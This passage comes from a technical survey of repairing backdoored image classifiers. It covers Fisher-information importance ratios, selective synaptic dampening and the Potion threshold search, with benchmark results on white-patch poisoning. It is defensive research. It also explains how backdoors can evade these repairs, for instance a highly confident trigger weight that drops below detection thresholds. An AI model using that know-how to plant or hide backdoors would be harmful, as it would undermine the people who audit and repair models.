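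They judged success by comparison with a network retrained without the chosen examples. In one test, they tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier forget 100 images of a single class. A network retrained without those images got 19.3% of them wrong. Adding noise raised the original network's error on them from zero to 23.3%, close to the target, but also raised its error on test images from 14.4% to 19.8%. One likely reason is that the noise changes every weight that seems unimportant for the remaining data, including weights unrelated to the 100 images.

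Golatkar and colleagues also measured how quickly each network could relearn what it had forgotten. Fine-tuning on random labels could make a network misclassify the removed class, but the network relearned that class quickly, so its weights probably still held much of the information. A backdoor that seems to have gone may likewise remain in the weights.

Their comparison with a retrained network is less useful against backdoors, because a network retrained on partly cleaned data may also have the backdoor. Later Fisher-based forgetting methods, including selective synaptic dampening, compare scores on two sets of data and shrink weights instead of adding noise.

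### Flagging unusual inputs

Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, looked for suspicious inputs to a network whose parameters nobody had tampered with. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

Martin and Elster's method uses the same squared derivatives as a backdoor search but combines them differently. In a table of these values with a row for each input and a column for each parameter, a backdoor search averages each column to get one score per parameter, while Martin and Elster's simplest measure adds up each row to get one score per input. A high row total suggests that the input doesn't fit what the network has learned.

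On handwritten digits, their attack cut a network's accuracy from 98.5% to 52.5%. The total separated attacked images from the originals with an area under the curve of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference was less striking on CIFAR-10.

A backdoor trigger could easily get past this test, because the network learned the trigger in training and may classify triggered inputs with very high confidence. In the toy model, the total is 0.035 on the triggered input and 0.105 on the clean one, so the triggered input looks more normal. In 2025, Li and colleagues listed pruning, sparse training, measuring task similarity, continual learning and model merging as uses of the Fisher diagonal. Their list, which wasn't meant to be complete, didn't include adversarial detection.

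### Why finding a backdoor is harder

In *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine parts of this earlier work to search for a backdoor. Their network uses traffic patterns to guess which website a user of the anonymity service Tor is visiting. They start with a few test samples that contain the trigger, estimate which training samples influenced the network's wrong answers, and treat those training samples as poison. They then compute Fisher values on the poison and on the remaining data, and suppress the parameters that score high on the poison but relatively low on the rest.

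| Use | Data needed | Quantity used or ranked | Action | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights (EWC) | Old task's data | F | Resist changes to high-scoring weights | Some forgetting, or slower learning |
| Pruning | One dataset, usually the training set | θ² × F | Delete low-scoring weights | Often small, and retraining can repair it |
| Forgetting by noise | Data to keep | F | Add most noise to low-scoring weights | Information remains, or accuracy falls |
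| Adversarial detection | The suspect input, plus normal inputs to set a cut-off | Total F for the input | Flag high-scoring inputs | A missed attack or a false alarm |
| Backdoor location | Poisoned samples and a comparison set | F on poison ÷ F on comparison set | Shrink weights with high ratios | The backdoor survives, or clean accuracy falls |

Protection and pruning use the score on one set of data, whereas a backdoor search needs the relative size of two scores. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared Fisher values across tasks to see whether two tasks relied on the same weights. When the tasks' pixel orders were very different, the early layers overlapped little, but the layers near the output overlapped more because both tasks used the same digit labels. They measured overlap layer by layer, which is too coarse to identify individual weights.

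Errors of scale also matter more in a backdoor search than in pruning or EWC. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the order in which a developer prunes weights, and with EWC the developer can offset it by lowering λ. Li and colleagues note that many applications are unaffected by such rescaling. In a backdoor search, an error that affects only one of the two sets of scores, such as the batch-gradient error described earlier, can change how many weights pass a fixed threshold.

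Pruning is also safer because it deletes the weights whose removal is estimated to do the least damage, while a backdoor repair may shrink weights that the network needs. Suppose one weight has a Fisher value of 0.5 on the poison and 0.05 on the comparison set, while a second weight of the same size has values of 0.0005 and 0.00005. Both have an importance ratio of 10, so dampening shrinks them equally. By the pruning formula, however, deleting the first would do 1,000 times as much damage on the comparison set as deleting the second. A defender can spot such cases by checking θ² × F on the comparison set before changing any weights.

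Mistakes are also harder to undo in backdoor defense. Theis and colleagues point out that retraining can correct a bad pruning decision, sometimes well enough to hide a poor pruning method. A defender needs trusted clean data to retrain safely.

Finally, the results of the earlier uses could be tested directly. A developer can measure accuracy on the old task after EWC or on the whole task after pruning, and Martin and Elster knew which images they had attacked. A list of supposedly altered weights often can't be checked this way, because nobody knows what values clean training would have produced. Yuan and colleagues report accuracy of about 80% on both poisoned and test data after their repair. This is good evidence that the repaired network works but weaker evidence that the list of parameters is correct, since suppressing a different set might have worked as well.

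## Scoring parameters by comparing poisoned with clean data

Selective synaptic dampening uses two sets of Fisher scores to repair a network. Foster and colleagues designed it to make a network forget ordinary training data, such as photographs of one person, and Goel and colleagues later applied it to the white-patch backdoor in the running example. Once the defender has the scores, the repair takes a single pass over the parameters.

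### The rule

The defender computes the diagonal Fisher information of every parameter on the discovered poison (F_p) and again on the comparison set (F_c). The importance ratio is

R = F_p / F_c

The defender changes a parameter only if its ratio exceeds a threshold, α. The new value is the old value multiplied by

β = the smaller of 1 and λ/R

where λ is a second setting that controls how much the parameter shrinks. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a parameter with a ratio of 8 keeps its full value, one with a ratio of 20 keeps 5% of it, and one with a ratio of 200 keeps 0.5%.

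Foster and colleagues developed this rule from a cruder one, which sets every parameter with any importance for the unwanted data to zero. That would ruin the network, since most parameters have at least some importance. Adding a threshold protects parameters that are important for the other data, but a parameter just over the threshold would still be set to zero, like one far above it. So instead of deleting parameters, they shrink them in proportion to the ratio.

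Testing whether F_p is greater than α × F_c is safer than dividing F_p by F_c, because a parameter that scores zero on both sets would produce zero divided by zero. The published pseudocode takes the smaller of the shrunken weight and the original weight, whereas the equation in the same paper takes the smaller of λ/R and 1. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would never shrink a negative weight. For a weight of −6 with a ratio of 100, it would keep −6 because −6 is smaller than −0.06.

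### The two settings

Every selected parameter has a ratio above α, so dampening leaves it with less than λ/α of its value, which in practice is close to deletion. For most of their tests on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1, which removes more than 90% of each selected weight. For face recognition they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which removes more than 99.8%.

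Setting λ equal to α makes the rule smoother, because a parameter just over the threshold hardly changes. Goel and colleagues found that λ needed tuning relative to α, and tried values from a tenth of α to ten times α. If λ is larger than α, selected parameters with ratios below λ don't change, so λ becomes the effective threshold.

α seems to matter much more than λ. In *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) searched over both settings while removing the class "rocket" from a network trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Changing λ made little difference, except that setting it to zero cut accuracy sharply. They attribute the drop to dead units that no longer pass on any signal. That explanation may not apply everywhere, because the face-recognition settings shrank the selected weights to almost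 nothing, yet accuracy on the other faces fell only from 98.52% to 98.42%.

The useful range of α also depended on the task. Schoepf and colleagues found that values from about 10 to 80 worked well for removing rockets when they were a separate class. When the same rocket images were part of a broader vehicle class, the range was only about 5 to 25.

### Why changing a few parameters might be enough

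The rule assumes that what the network learned from the unwanted data is stored mostly in a few parameters that matter little for anything else. Foster and colleagues base this assumption on earlier findings that large networks memorise particular training examples and that parameters in later layers can be highly specialised.

A backdoor is a slightly different case, because the network learns the same rule from all the poisoned images. That rule could still plausibly be concentrated in a small number of weights, since a network that already recognises frogs and trucks only has to add a link from the white patch to class zero. However, ordinary training does not force the link into so few weights.

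Goel and colleagues tested the assumption by plotting every parameter's importance ratio. With the patch backdoor, a few ratios reached about 800. When they instead swapped half the labels between two classes, a corruption that dampening failed to repair, no ratio reached 200. They concluded that the backdoor depended on a few parameters, while the label confusion was more spread out.

The gap between 800 and 200 is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they poisoned 1% of the images for the backdoor but mislabelled 10% for the confusion test, and a larger tampered share lowers the highest ratio a parameter can reach. If the plotted ratios came from those experiments, this difference explains part of the gap. The better evidence is that dampening the parameters with high ratios weakened the backdoor.

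### Results on ordinary data

In the original tests, which involved no backdoors, Foster and colleagues removed whole classes, parts of classes and random images, then compared the results with networks retrained without that data. The table gives some of their results, including one clear failure.

| Data to forget and network | Accuracy on that data, before and after | Accuracy on other data, before and after | Other data, after retraining |
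|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, ResNet-18 | 80.90% → 0% | 76.27% → 74.54% | 72.83% |
| Rockets, vision transformer | 94.70% → 0% | 88.88% → 88.90% | 90.07% |
| Babies, ResNet-18, α = 10 | 72.48% → 0% | 76.38% → 44.05% | 73.10% |
| Babies, ResNet-18, α = 20 | 72.48% → 0% | 76.38% → 72.98% | 73.10% |
| 100 random images, ResNet-18 | 95.30% → 93.61% | 90.71% → 88.68% | 91.45% |

Removing rockets from ResNet-18 by dampening took 120 seconds, compared with 1,805 for retraining. A membership inference attack uses a network's outputs to infer whether an image was in its training data. The attack identified 93.4% of the rocket images as training data before dampening and 2.2% afterwards, close to the 1.04% for a retrained network.

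The random images are a less informative test, because even a network that had never trained on them classified 94.1% of them correctly. The "baby" result is more worrying for a defender, because the threshold that had worked for other classes destroyed much of the network's ordinary ability. Doubling the threshold fixed the problem.

Foster and colleagues report that removing the rocket class changed only 1.7% of the parameters. In this network, that is still nearly 190,000 weights, too many to inspect by hand.

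The same comparison can guide repairs in models descended from the original. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, use Fisher scores from a starting model to find which parameters to change in models that inherit from it. When they removed one class, accuracy averaged 0% on that class and 94.53% on the rest. When they removed several, accuracy on the rest fell to 84.77%. They tested the removal of classes, so it is still unknown whether the approach could trace a backdoor from a base model to its descendants.

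### What undiscovered poison does to the ratio

The comparison set usually contains poison, which raises F_c for the very parameters that the defender wants to find. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a share e of the comparison set is poison, and a parameter's average importance is C on clean data and P on all the poison. Then

F_c = (1 − e)C + eP

If the discovered poison is typical of all the poison, F_p equals P, and the ratio is

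R = P / ((1 − e)C + eP)

C can't be negative, so the denominator is at least eP and the ratio can't exceed 1/e. Goel and colleagues poisoned 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the training data, which gives upper limits of 500, 100 and 50. Here is how 1% poison changes ratios of different sizes:

| Ratio with a perfectly clean comparison set (P/C) | Ratio with 1% poison |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50 |
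| 1,000 | 91 |
| No upper limit (C = 0) | 100 |

Contamination compresses the high ratios but never changes their order, so it doesn't affect a defender who shrinks a fixed number of top-ranked parameters, as Yuan and colleagues do. But it can leave a defender who uses a fixed threshold with no parameters selected. However specialised the trigger weights are, α = 100 selects none at 1% contamination, and even α = 10 selects none at 10%.

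Contamination also limits how much a selected parameter can shrink. With λ = 1, the parameter keeps at least a fraction e of its value, so 1% contamination leaves at least 1% of a trigger weight. This does little harm to the repair, since a weight at 1% of its former size usually has little effect.

A defender can use the bound to roughly estimate how much of the comparison set is poison, because e can be at most 1/R for any parameter. If the highest ratio were 100, at most 1% of the set, or 500 of the 50,000 images, would be poison. But the highest of several million noisy ratios will tend to be too high, which makes this estimate too low.

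### Why measured ratios can exceed the bound

Goel and colleagues observed ratios of about 800, which is higher than the bound allows at any of their three poison rates. At least one of the bound's assumptions must therefore have failed.

One possible reason is that the comparison set left out the discovered poison. Leaving it out barely changes a typical parameter's score, but it lowers a trigger weight's score on the comparison set, which comes almost entirely from poison. In the running example, leaving out 50 discovered images raises the limit only from 100 to 111. If the defender had found 438 of the 500, leaving them out would raise the limit to about 800.

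The discovered poison may also be unrepresentative. A random sample is typical on average, but an automatic filter may find only the most obvious triggers, which could depend on some parameters more than the rest of the poison does. Even then, a firmer limit applies if the comparison set includes the discovered poison. Fifty images are 0.1% of the 50,000, so F_c must be at least 0.1% of F_p, and no ratio can exceed 1,000. The defender knows both numbers and can use this limit to check the code, since a higher ratio means that it scored the two datasets in different ways.

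Squaring batch gradients is one way this can happen. Goel and colleagues used batches of 512 images. In the toy model with 1% poison, scoring the discovered poison as one batch and the comparison set in random batches of 512 would give the trigger weight a ratio of about 8,400 instead of 100. Inconsistent labels can inflate the ratio even more. Using the corrected label for the discovered poison and the attacker's label in the comparison set would raise the empirical Fisher ratio to about 300,000.

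Using a small comparison set to save time can also break the bound. If 0.2% of the training data is poisoned, a random sample of 500 images has a 37% chance of containing no poisoned images. The denominator would then be zero for a trigger weight that clean images never use.

### Completing the toy example

The toy model has an ordinary weight of 2 and a trigger weight of 6. Suppose the comparison set is 99% clean inputs of the form (1, 0) and 1% triggered inputs of the form (−1, 1), and the defender has found some of the triggered ones. With the model Fisher, the scores are:

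| Weight | Score on discovered poison | Score on comparison set | Ratio | Value before | Value after (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0177 | 0.104 | 0.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Trigger | 0.0177 | 0.000177 | 100 | 6 | 0.06 |

The two weights have the same score on the poisoned data, so that score alone cannot distinguish them. Comparing it with the score on clean data separates the weights by a factor of almost 600, and the usual threshold of 10 selects only the trigger weight.

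On the triggered input, the repair lowers z from 4 to −2 + 0.06 = −1.94, so the model assigns the input to its true class, class 0, with probability 0.87. The clean input doesn't use the trigger weight, so its prediction stays at 0.88 for class 1. The repair stops the attack and also restores the correct prediction on the triggered input, because the ordinary weight still contributes the −2 that favors class 0.

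The repair doesn't require a precise λ. Any λ below about 33 brings the trigger weight below 2, which is enough for the ordinary evidence to outweigh the trigger. With λ = 50, the trigger weight would fall only to 3, and the attack would still work.

### What the toy example hides

The toy model has one weight that only the backdoor uses, but in a real network the backdoor and ordinary classification may share some parts. Suppose the feature that detects the trigger also responds weakly to clean images, so that the clean input becomes (1, 0.2). The trigger weight's ratio then falls from 100 to 10.6. A threshold of 10 would still select the weight, but a threshold of 20, which fixed the "baby" test, would miss the weight and leave the backdoor in place. Dampening the weight would restore the correct class on the triggered input but lower the model's confidence on the clean input from 0.96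 to 0.89.

This kind of overlap also lets a stronger backdoor escape detection. If the trigger weight in this modified model grows from 6 to 10, its ratio drops from 10.6 to 0.48, because the extra confidence shrinks the scores on triggered inputs much more than on clean ones. No sensible threshold would then select it. With the label-free measure based on the raw output, the ratio rises from 5.9 to 9.2, so a defender who suspects a very confident backdoor should compute both measures.

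Parameters with tiny scores cause the opposite problem, because a parameter that does almost nothing can still have a high ratio. Suppose a weight scores 0.000000001 on the poison and a thousandth of that on clean data. With 1% poison in the comparison set, its ratio is 91, close to that of the toy trigger weight, although its score on the poison is about 18 million times smaller. Shrinking it would probably do no harm, but thousands of such weights could crowd the list of suspects. A defender can remove many of them by also requiring a minimum value of θ² × F_p, the pruning score on the discovered poison.

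Rounding makes this worse. If a low-precision number format rounds a very small F_c to zero but leaves F_p nonzero, the rule sets the weight to exactly zero.

Dampening also changes many parameters at once, and the diagonal scores ignore how those changes combine. This may partly explain why the "baby" test went so badly at α = 10, although the threshold may also have let through some weights that were individually important.

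Effects can also multiply from one layer to the next. If a signal passes through three selected weights in a row and each weight keeps 10% of its value, only 0.1% of the signal gets through. This helps if the signal comes from the trigger, but is harmful if an ordinary feature uses the same path.

### What a selected parameter shows

Parameters with a high ratio are good candidates for the ones responsible for the backdoor. If dampening all the selected parameters lowers the attack success rate, the group as a whole contributed to the backdoor. Some of those parameters may still have contributed nothing, and parameters outside the group may have been just as necessary.

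A successful repair also does not mean that the network can no longer recognise the trigger. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) found that methods for removing a class often leave information about it in the network's inner layers, or rely heavily on shifting the biases of the final layer. By analogy, a repair could stop the white patch from causing an "airplane" classification while the network still detects the patch internally.

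The ratio is much weaker evidence of which parameters the attack altered. When Foster and colleagues removed the rocket class from an ordinary network, the rule selected nearly 190,000 weights that nobody had tampered with, because they were more important for rockets than for the rest of the data. A parameter can therefore have a high ratio on poisoned images even if clean training would have given it the same value.

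The ratio can also miss an altered parameter. Training on triggered inputs with the attacker's label pushes the toy model's ordinary weight down, because those inputs have x₁ = −1. Clean training might have given that weight a value of 2.3 instead of 2, so it would count as altered even though its ratio is only 0.17. Dampening doesn't recover clean values, because it moves every selected weight towards zero regardless of the value clean training would have given it.

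## Setting the threshold when only part of the poison is known

A dampening threshold that is too high leaves the backdoor in place, and one that is too low damages the network's ordinary abilities. A defender who has found only some of the poisoned samples can't easily tell which has happened, because the data available for checking may also contain poison. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from a benchmark by Goel and colleagues and from *Potion*, in which Schoepf and colleagues used that benchmark to test a new importance measure and an automatic threshold search.

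### The benchmark

Goel and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 and a larger one, WideResNet-28x10, on CIFAR-100. In each dataset they poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 of the 50,000 training images with the white patch and the label for class zero. They gave each repair method a random 10% of the poisoned images, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, for a total of 60 combinations of dataset, amount of poison and discovery rate.

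They measured the repaired networks' accuracy on new test images, separately for those with the patch, to assess healing, and those without it.

### Why most methods failed

Four of the five methods that Goel and colleagues compared train on the data left after the defender removes the discovered poison, so the undiscovered poison can restore the backdoor. Two of the four are retraining and fine-tuning. The third, SCRUB, alternates between pushing the network away from its old answers on the discovered poison and training it to keep its old answers on the remaining data, including the undiscovered poison. The fourth, Bad Teacher, trains the network to copy a randomly initialised network on the discovered poison, which encourages random answers on triggered images instead of correct ones.

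Like retraining, the other three methods removed the backdoor reliably only once the defender had found more than about 80% of the poison. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, contrast such poison with random labelling errors, which do less harm if left in the training set because each mostly affects only its own image.

SCRUB did much better on a medical dataset with two classes, where a network that moves away from the wrong answer can only move towards the right one.

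Only dampening restored most of the accuracy on patched images when the defender had found just 10% of the poison, and it took 1.8 minutes compared with 49.9 for retraining. But with 1% of the data poisoned, it cut accuracy on ordinary images by 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100. The other four methods changed that accuracy by less than one point.

Dampening was also very sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried ten values of α, from 0.1 to a million, with five values of λ for each, and kept the best of the 50 results in every scenario. Of the settings that best preserved ordinary accuracy, only a few also undid the poison's effects well.

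### How near-zero scores damage the network

Schoepf and colleagues suspect that most of the damage comes from errors in the importance scores. If an error brings a parameter's score on the comparison set close to zero, that parameter's importance ratio can become enormous.

Suppose a parameter has a true score of 0.002 on the poison and 0.001 on the comparison set. Its ratio is 2, which is below a threshold of 10, so dampening doesn't change it. If the defender instead estimates the comparison score as 0.0001, the ratio becomes 20 and dampening removes 95% of a weight that the network needs. An error in the other direction usually does less harm, because the defender leaves one more weight unchanged.

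### Why accuracy on contaminated data is misleading

Goel and colleagues chose among their 50 settings by averaging accuracy on a validation set and the share of the discovered poisoned samples on which the network's prediction changed. Schoepf and colleagues argue that both measures can be misleading.

About a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images are real airplanes, so the attacker's label is correct for them. A perfectly repaired network should therefore still classify about five of 50 discovered images as "airplane". Forcing the network to misclassify those five would raise the share of changed answers from 90% to 100%. If the combined score weights this share and validation accuracy equally, the score improves unless validation accuracy falls by more than ten points.

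The problem can be worse with fewer images. A set of ten discovered images has about a one-in-four chance of containing two or more real aeroplanes, and the tuning would then tolerate a loss of at least 20 points. Schoepf and colleagues report that the original tuning sometimes produced drops of up to 20%, and they suggest this as the cause.

The other number, validation accuracy, is misleading if the validation data contains poison, because repairing the network can then lower it. In the running example, about 405 of the 450 undiscovered poisoned images are not aeroplanes. A perfect repair would change the network's predictions on all 405 from the false label to the true one, so accuracy measured against the labels in the contaminated training set would fall by 0.8 points. With 1,000 poisoned images and 10% of them discovered, the drop would be 1.6 points. A trusted clean validation set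 prevents this error, but not the one caused by the real aeroplanes.

### The new importance measure

Schoepf and colleagues start from the label-free measure that Foster and colleagues had already used in dampening, which is the sensitivity of the squared norm of the network's output to each parameter. They remove the square:

importance of parameter i = average of |∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θ_i|

Here f(x) is the list of outputs for input x, and ‖f(x)‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared outputs. The chain rule shows what the change does:

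∂‖f‖² / ∂θ_i = 2‖f‖ × ∂‖f‖ / ∂θ_i

The squared version therefore gives more weight to inputs that produce large outputs. If a parameter matters mainly for clean images with small outputs, squaring lowers its score on the comparison set relative to other parameters, which can make its ratio falsely high. If all outputs were the same size, the two versions would give identical ratios.

In a simulation with random outputs, Schoepf and colleagues found that the unsquared norm produced fewer extreme importance values than the squared norm, the cubed norm or the norm's square root. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark results because random outputs are a poor substitute for those of a real network.

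The toy model shows how the measures respond when a backdoor becomes more confident. In the version where clean inputs also weakly activate the trigger feature, and 1% of the comparison set is poison, the importance ratio of the trigger weight is:

| Measure | Trigger weight of 6 | Trigger weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Fisher | 10.6 | 0.48 |
| Empirical Fisher, labels as in the dataset | 5.1 | 0.009 |
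| Squared raw output | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| Unsquared raw output | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Both Fisher ratios fall sharply as the backdoor grows stronger, while the unsquared ratio stays constant. It does so only because the toy model has a single output that depends linearly on its weights, and in a real network it would vary somewhat. A moderate ratio also means weaker dampening. With λ = 1, a trigger weight of 10 would shrink to about 2.1, which is just large enough for the attack to still work.

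### The search

In earlier work on removing mislabelled data, Schoepf and colleagues set the threshold based on the share of the training data that the developer wanted to remove. If that share is s, the rule selects the log(1 + 100s) percent of parameters with the highest ratios. The logarithm reflects an assumption that similar samples rely on some of the same parameters, so removing twice as many samples doesn't require changing twice as many parameters.

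A defender who has found only part of the poison doesn't know the right value of s. In the running example, the 50 discovered images are 0.1% of the training set, so the formula (with a natural logarithm) selects 0.095% of the parameters. For all 500 poisoned images, it would select 0.69%, about seven times as many.

*Potion* therefore treats s as a guess and increases it until the network stops giving the attacker's answer on most of the discovered poison:

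1. Compute every parameter's importance on the comparison set and on the discovered poison.
2. Measure how often the network gives the attacker's label on the discovered poison. Set the stopping level at 20% of this figure.
3. Divide the number of discovered poisoned samples by the size of the training set, and multiply by 25 to get the starting value of s.
4. Select the log(1 + 100s) percent of parameters with the highest importance ratios. The lowest ratio in this group is the threshold, α.
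5. Starting from the original weights each time, dampen the selected parameters with λ = 1.
6. Test the repaired network on the discovered poison. If it gives the attacker's label less often than the stopping level, keep this network. Otherwise multiply s by 1.1 and return to step 4.

In the running example, the original network labels nearly all 50 discovered images as aeroplanes. The search stops when fewer than ten still get that label, which allows for the five or so that really are aeroplanes.

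The defender computes the importance scores once, and each later step needs only a new set of weights and a test on a few images. These later steps can run in parallel. Of the repairs that pass the stopping level, the defender keeps the one that changes the fewest parameters.

The published description is inconsistent in a way that matters to anyone writing their own code. The formula multiplies by 25, as in step 3, but the accompanying explanation fits division better, because it treats the number as a buffer that ensures a safe start and claims that a smaller one would save time. With 50 discovered images, the search starts with 1.25% of the parameters if 25 is a multiplier and 0.004% if it is a divisor. Schoepf and colleagues report that none of their searches stopped at the first step, so if a search does stop there, the defender should restart it from a smaller s.

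The formula for α also divides importance on the comparison set by importance on the poison, which is the inverse of the ratio in the selection rule. The printed loop compares the new accuracy with the original accuracy and leaves out the 20%. The steps above follow the written explanation on both points.

### Where to stop

Schoepf and colleagues use "over-forgetting" for changes that go beyond what is needed to remove the backdoor and begin to damage the network. Their search relies on the observation that, as the threshold falls, accuracy on the discovered poison drops sharply when the backdoor fails, before ordinary accuracy suffers serious damage. The drop can therefore indicate both that the backdoor has failed and that lowering the threshold further risks serious damage.

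A fairly wide range of stopping levels is safe. On CIFAR-10, levels below about 10% damaged the network, because the search could reach them only by making the network misclassify real aeroplanes. Levels of 50% or more could stop the search before it had fully removed the backdoor. REM uses 20% again for several other methods, and recommends a level above random chance but below the network's normal accuracy.

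The right stopping level therefore depends on the number of classes. If an attacker adds a trigger to random images in a balanced two-class dataset, about half of them already belong to the target class. A 20% level would force the network to misclassify many of those images, so the defender would need a level above 50%.

Any fixed threshold is less reliable when the sample is small. With ten discovered images, the search continues until at most one gets the attacker's label. If two or more are real aeroplanes, the search can't stop until the network mislabels at least one of them. Clean images that the defender has wrongly flagged as poison cause the same problem, since a healthy network should keep giving them their existing labels. Goel and colleagues list such false positives as a complication they did not test.

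The search also has no built-in limit on how much it damages the network, which matters when the unwanted behaviour isn't concentrated in a few parameters. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues ran *Potion* on CIFAR-10 networks with three kinds of corruption: the patch backdoor, swapped labels between two classes, and random labelling errors. Averaged over all three, accuracy on clean test images fell from 90.87% before the repair to 55.78% after it. *Potion* did well on the backdoor, so the drop mostly reflects severe failures on the other two. A defender can monitor clean accuracy, even on a small trusted set, and stop the search if it falls sharply.

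### Results on the benchmark

*Potion* reports healing relative to a network trained with all the poison removed, which counts as 100%. If that network classified 90% of patched test images correctly, a healing score of 93.72% would mean an accuracy of about 84%. The figures below are averages over all 60 scenarios, each followed by its spread.

| Method | Poison healed | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
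|---|---|---|
| Unsquared norm, new search | 93.72% ± 1.99 | −1.41 ± 0.92 |
| Squared norm, new search | 92.49% ± 3.58 | −2.62 ± 4.01 |
| Fisher, new search | 87.52% ± 11.18 | −3.76 ± 5.98 |
| Fisher, original 50 settings | 83.41% ± 14.07 | −5.68 ± 4.42 |
| Retraining without the discovered poison | 40.68% ± 32.16 | +0.04 ± 0.33 |
| No repair | 18.24% ± 6.85 | 0 |

The full method did best on average among the repairs, and its results varied much less than the others'. This consistency is valuable to a defender, who has one network to repair and can't average over 60 attempts.

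Retraining's average covers two very different outcomes. It healed 99.99% when the defender had found all the poison, but gave little benefit when much of the poison remained. The full method healed 94.50% with all the poison known, barely more than its average across all discovery rates, so its shortfall from 100% must come mostly from the limits of dampening rather than from missing poison. A defender who is confident of having found every poisoned sample should therefore retrain, if retraining is practical.

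On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the full method took 11.29 ± 2.12 seconds. The version with the squared norm took 13.41 ± 3.90 seconds, the original Fisher method took 4.42 ± 0.13 seconds for a single setting, and retraining took 141.10 ± 1.38 seconds. Computing the importance scores took more than four seconds, and each of the 30 or more search steps took about 0.2 seconds. On CIFAR-100, computing the scores took more than 65 seconds and each step took about one second, so the search added less time relative to computing the scores.

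A defence can lower accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied eight other defences to backdoored networks and to near-identical twins trained with ten or fewer poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. Seven of the defences lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth usually destroyed the twins. Two defences lowered accuracy more on the twin than on the backdoored network. A similar test of dampening would show how much of the 1.41- or 5.68-point loss comes from removing a backdoor.

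### Separating the measure from the search

The full method healed 10.31 percentage points more than the original Fisher method and lost 4.27 points less accuracy. The intermediate results show where these gains came from:

| Change | Extra healing (points) | Accuracy saved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 50 settings → new search, both with Fisher | 4.11 | 1.92 |
| Fisher → squared norm, both with new search | 4.97 | 1.14 |
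| Squared → unsquared norm, both with new search | 1.23 | 1.21 |

The search accounts for about 40% of the extra healing and 45% of the saved accuracy, and the change of measure accounts for the rest. The split might differ if the changes were made in another order, since the comparison doesn't include the new measure with the original 50 settings. Removing the square mainly helped save accuracy, while replacing Fisher information with an output norm did more for healing.

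The step size of the search also matters. When Schoepf and colleagues doubled s at each step instead of raising it by 10%, healing rose to 95.64% for the full method and 90.04% for the Fisher version, with accuracy losses of 1.83 and 4.17 points. This suggests the standard search often stops slightly too early. Steps of 1% reduced the damage a little but took more than five times as long on CIFAR-10.

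These results favour output norms over the empirical Fisher, the form Schoepf and colleagues tested. The comparison doesn't include the model Fisher, so it doesn't show whether output norms are better than Fisher information in general.

Part of the benefit may also come from gentler dampening. If the approximate square-root relationship that Benzing found between the two measures held exactly, the top 1% of parameters would be the same under either. But a Fisher ratio of 100 would become 10, so a selected weight would keep 10% of its value instead of 1%. Running the same search with the square root of the Fisher values would show whether the output norm finds better parameters or just changes them less. In Benzing's continual-learning test on CIFAR images, taking the square root made almost no difference (73.5% accuracy against 73.1%), but that test didn't involve ratios or dampening.

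Because of this compression, a fixed threshold that works with Fisher scores can fail with the squared output norm. When Foster and colleagues removed rockets from a CIFAR-100 network, a threshold of 50 worked with Fisher scores but left accuracy on rockets at 71.88% with the squared output norm. A search that selects a percentage of parameters avoids this problem.

The choice of measure mattered less in the larger CIFAR-100 network, where the squared and unsquared norms gave similar results. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a larger network isolates the backdoor better and is less affected by each wrongly chosen parameter. They also kept the same settings when testing other triggers and vision transformers.

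### When only one poisoned sample is known

Schoepf and colleagues added a harder test in which the defender has found a single poisoned image. The full method healed 68.01% ± 14.61 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.34 points. The squared norm healed 60.60% ± 4.13 but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.94 points. Fisher information healed 18.24%, the same as no repair, and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. Retraining healed 19.49%.

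The Fisher result suggests that dampening left the network essentially unchanged. A likely reason is that the network was almost certain of its answer on the one poisoned image. With λ = 1, a selected parameter shrinks only if its importance ratio is above 1. When the network is that confident, every gradient of the loss is tiny and every ratio may fall below 1, as the empirical Fisher ratio did in the toy model, where it was 0.009. Lowering the threshold then selects more parameters but changes none of them. With more poisoned images, a few less confident predictions can dominate the average and keep some ratios high.

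A defender in this position can check the highest ratio before starting the search. If it is below 1, no choice of α will help, and the defender should switch to a measure based on the raw outputs or at least compute the Fisher information over every label.

Even with a better measure, a search that has only one image stops as soon as the network no longer gives that image the attacker's label, although the trigger may still work on other images. Schoepf and colleagues suggest a more aggressive stopping level for this case, but any level between zero and 100% gives the same stopping point, because the network either gives the single image the attacker's label or doesn't. Larger steps help because they tend to overshoot that point. Doubling s at each step raised healing to 80.64% and the accuracy loss to 1.92 points, while the Fisher version still did nothing.

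The defender could instead look for more of the poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can start from a single test image affected by the attack and trace the abnormal behaviour back to poisoned training data. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to a prediction. Retraining without the traced samples removed several kinds of poisoning. This approach takes longer than dampening, and the benchmark results suggest that retraining works only if the tracing finds most of the poison.

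## Working without known poisoned samples

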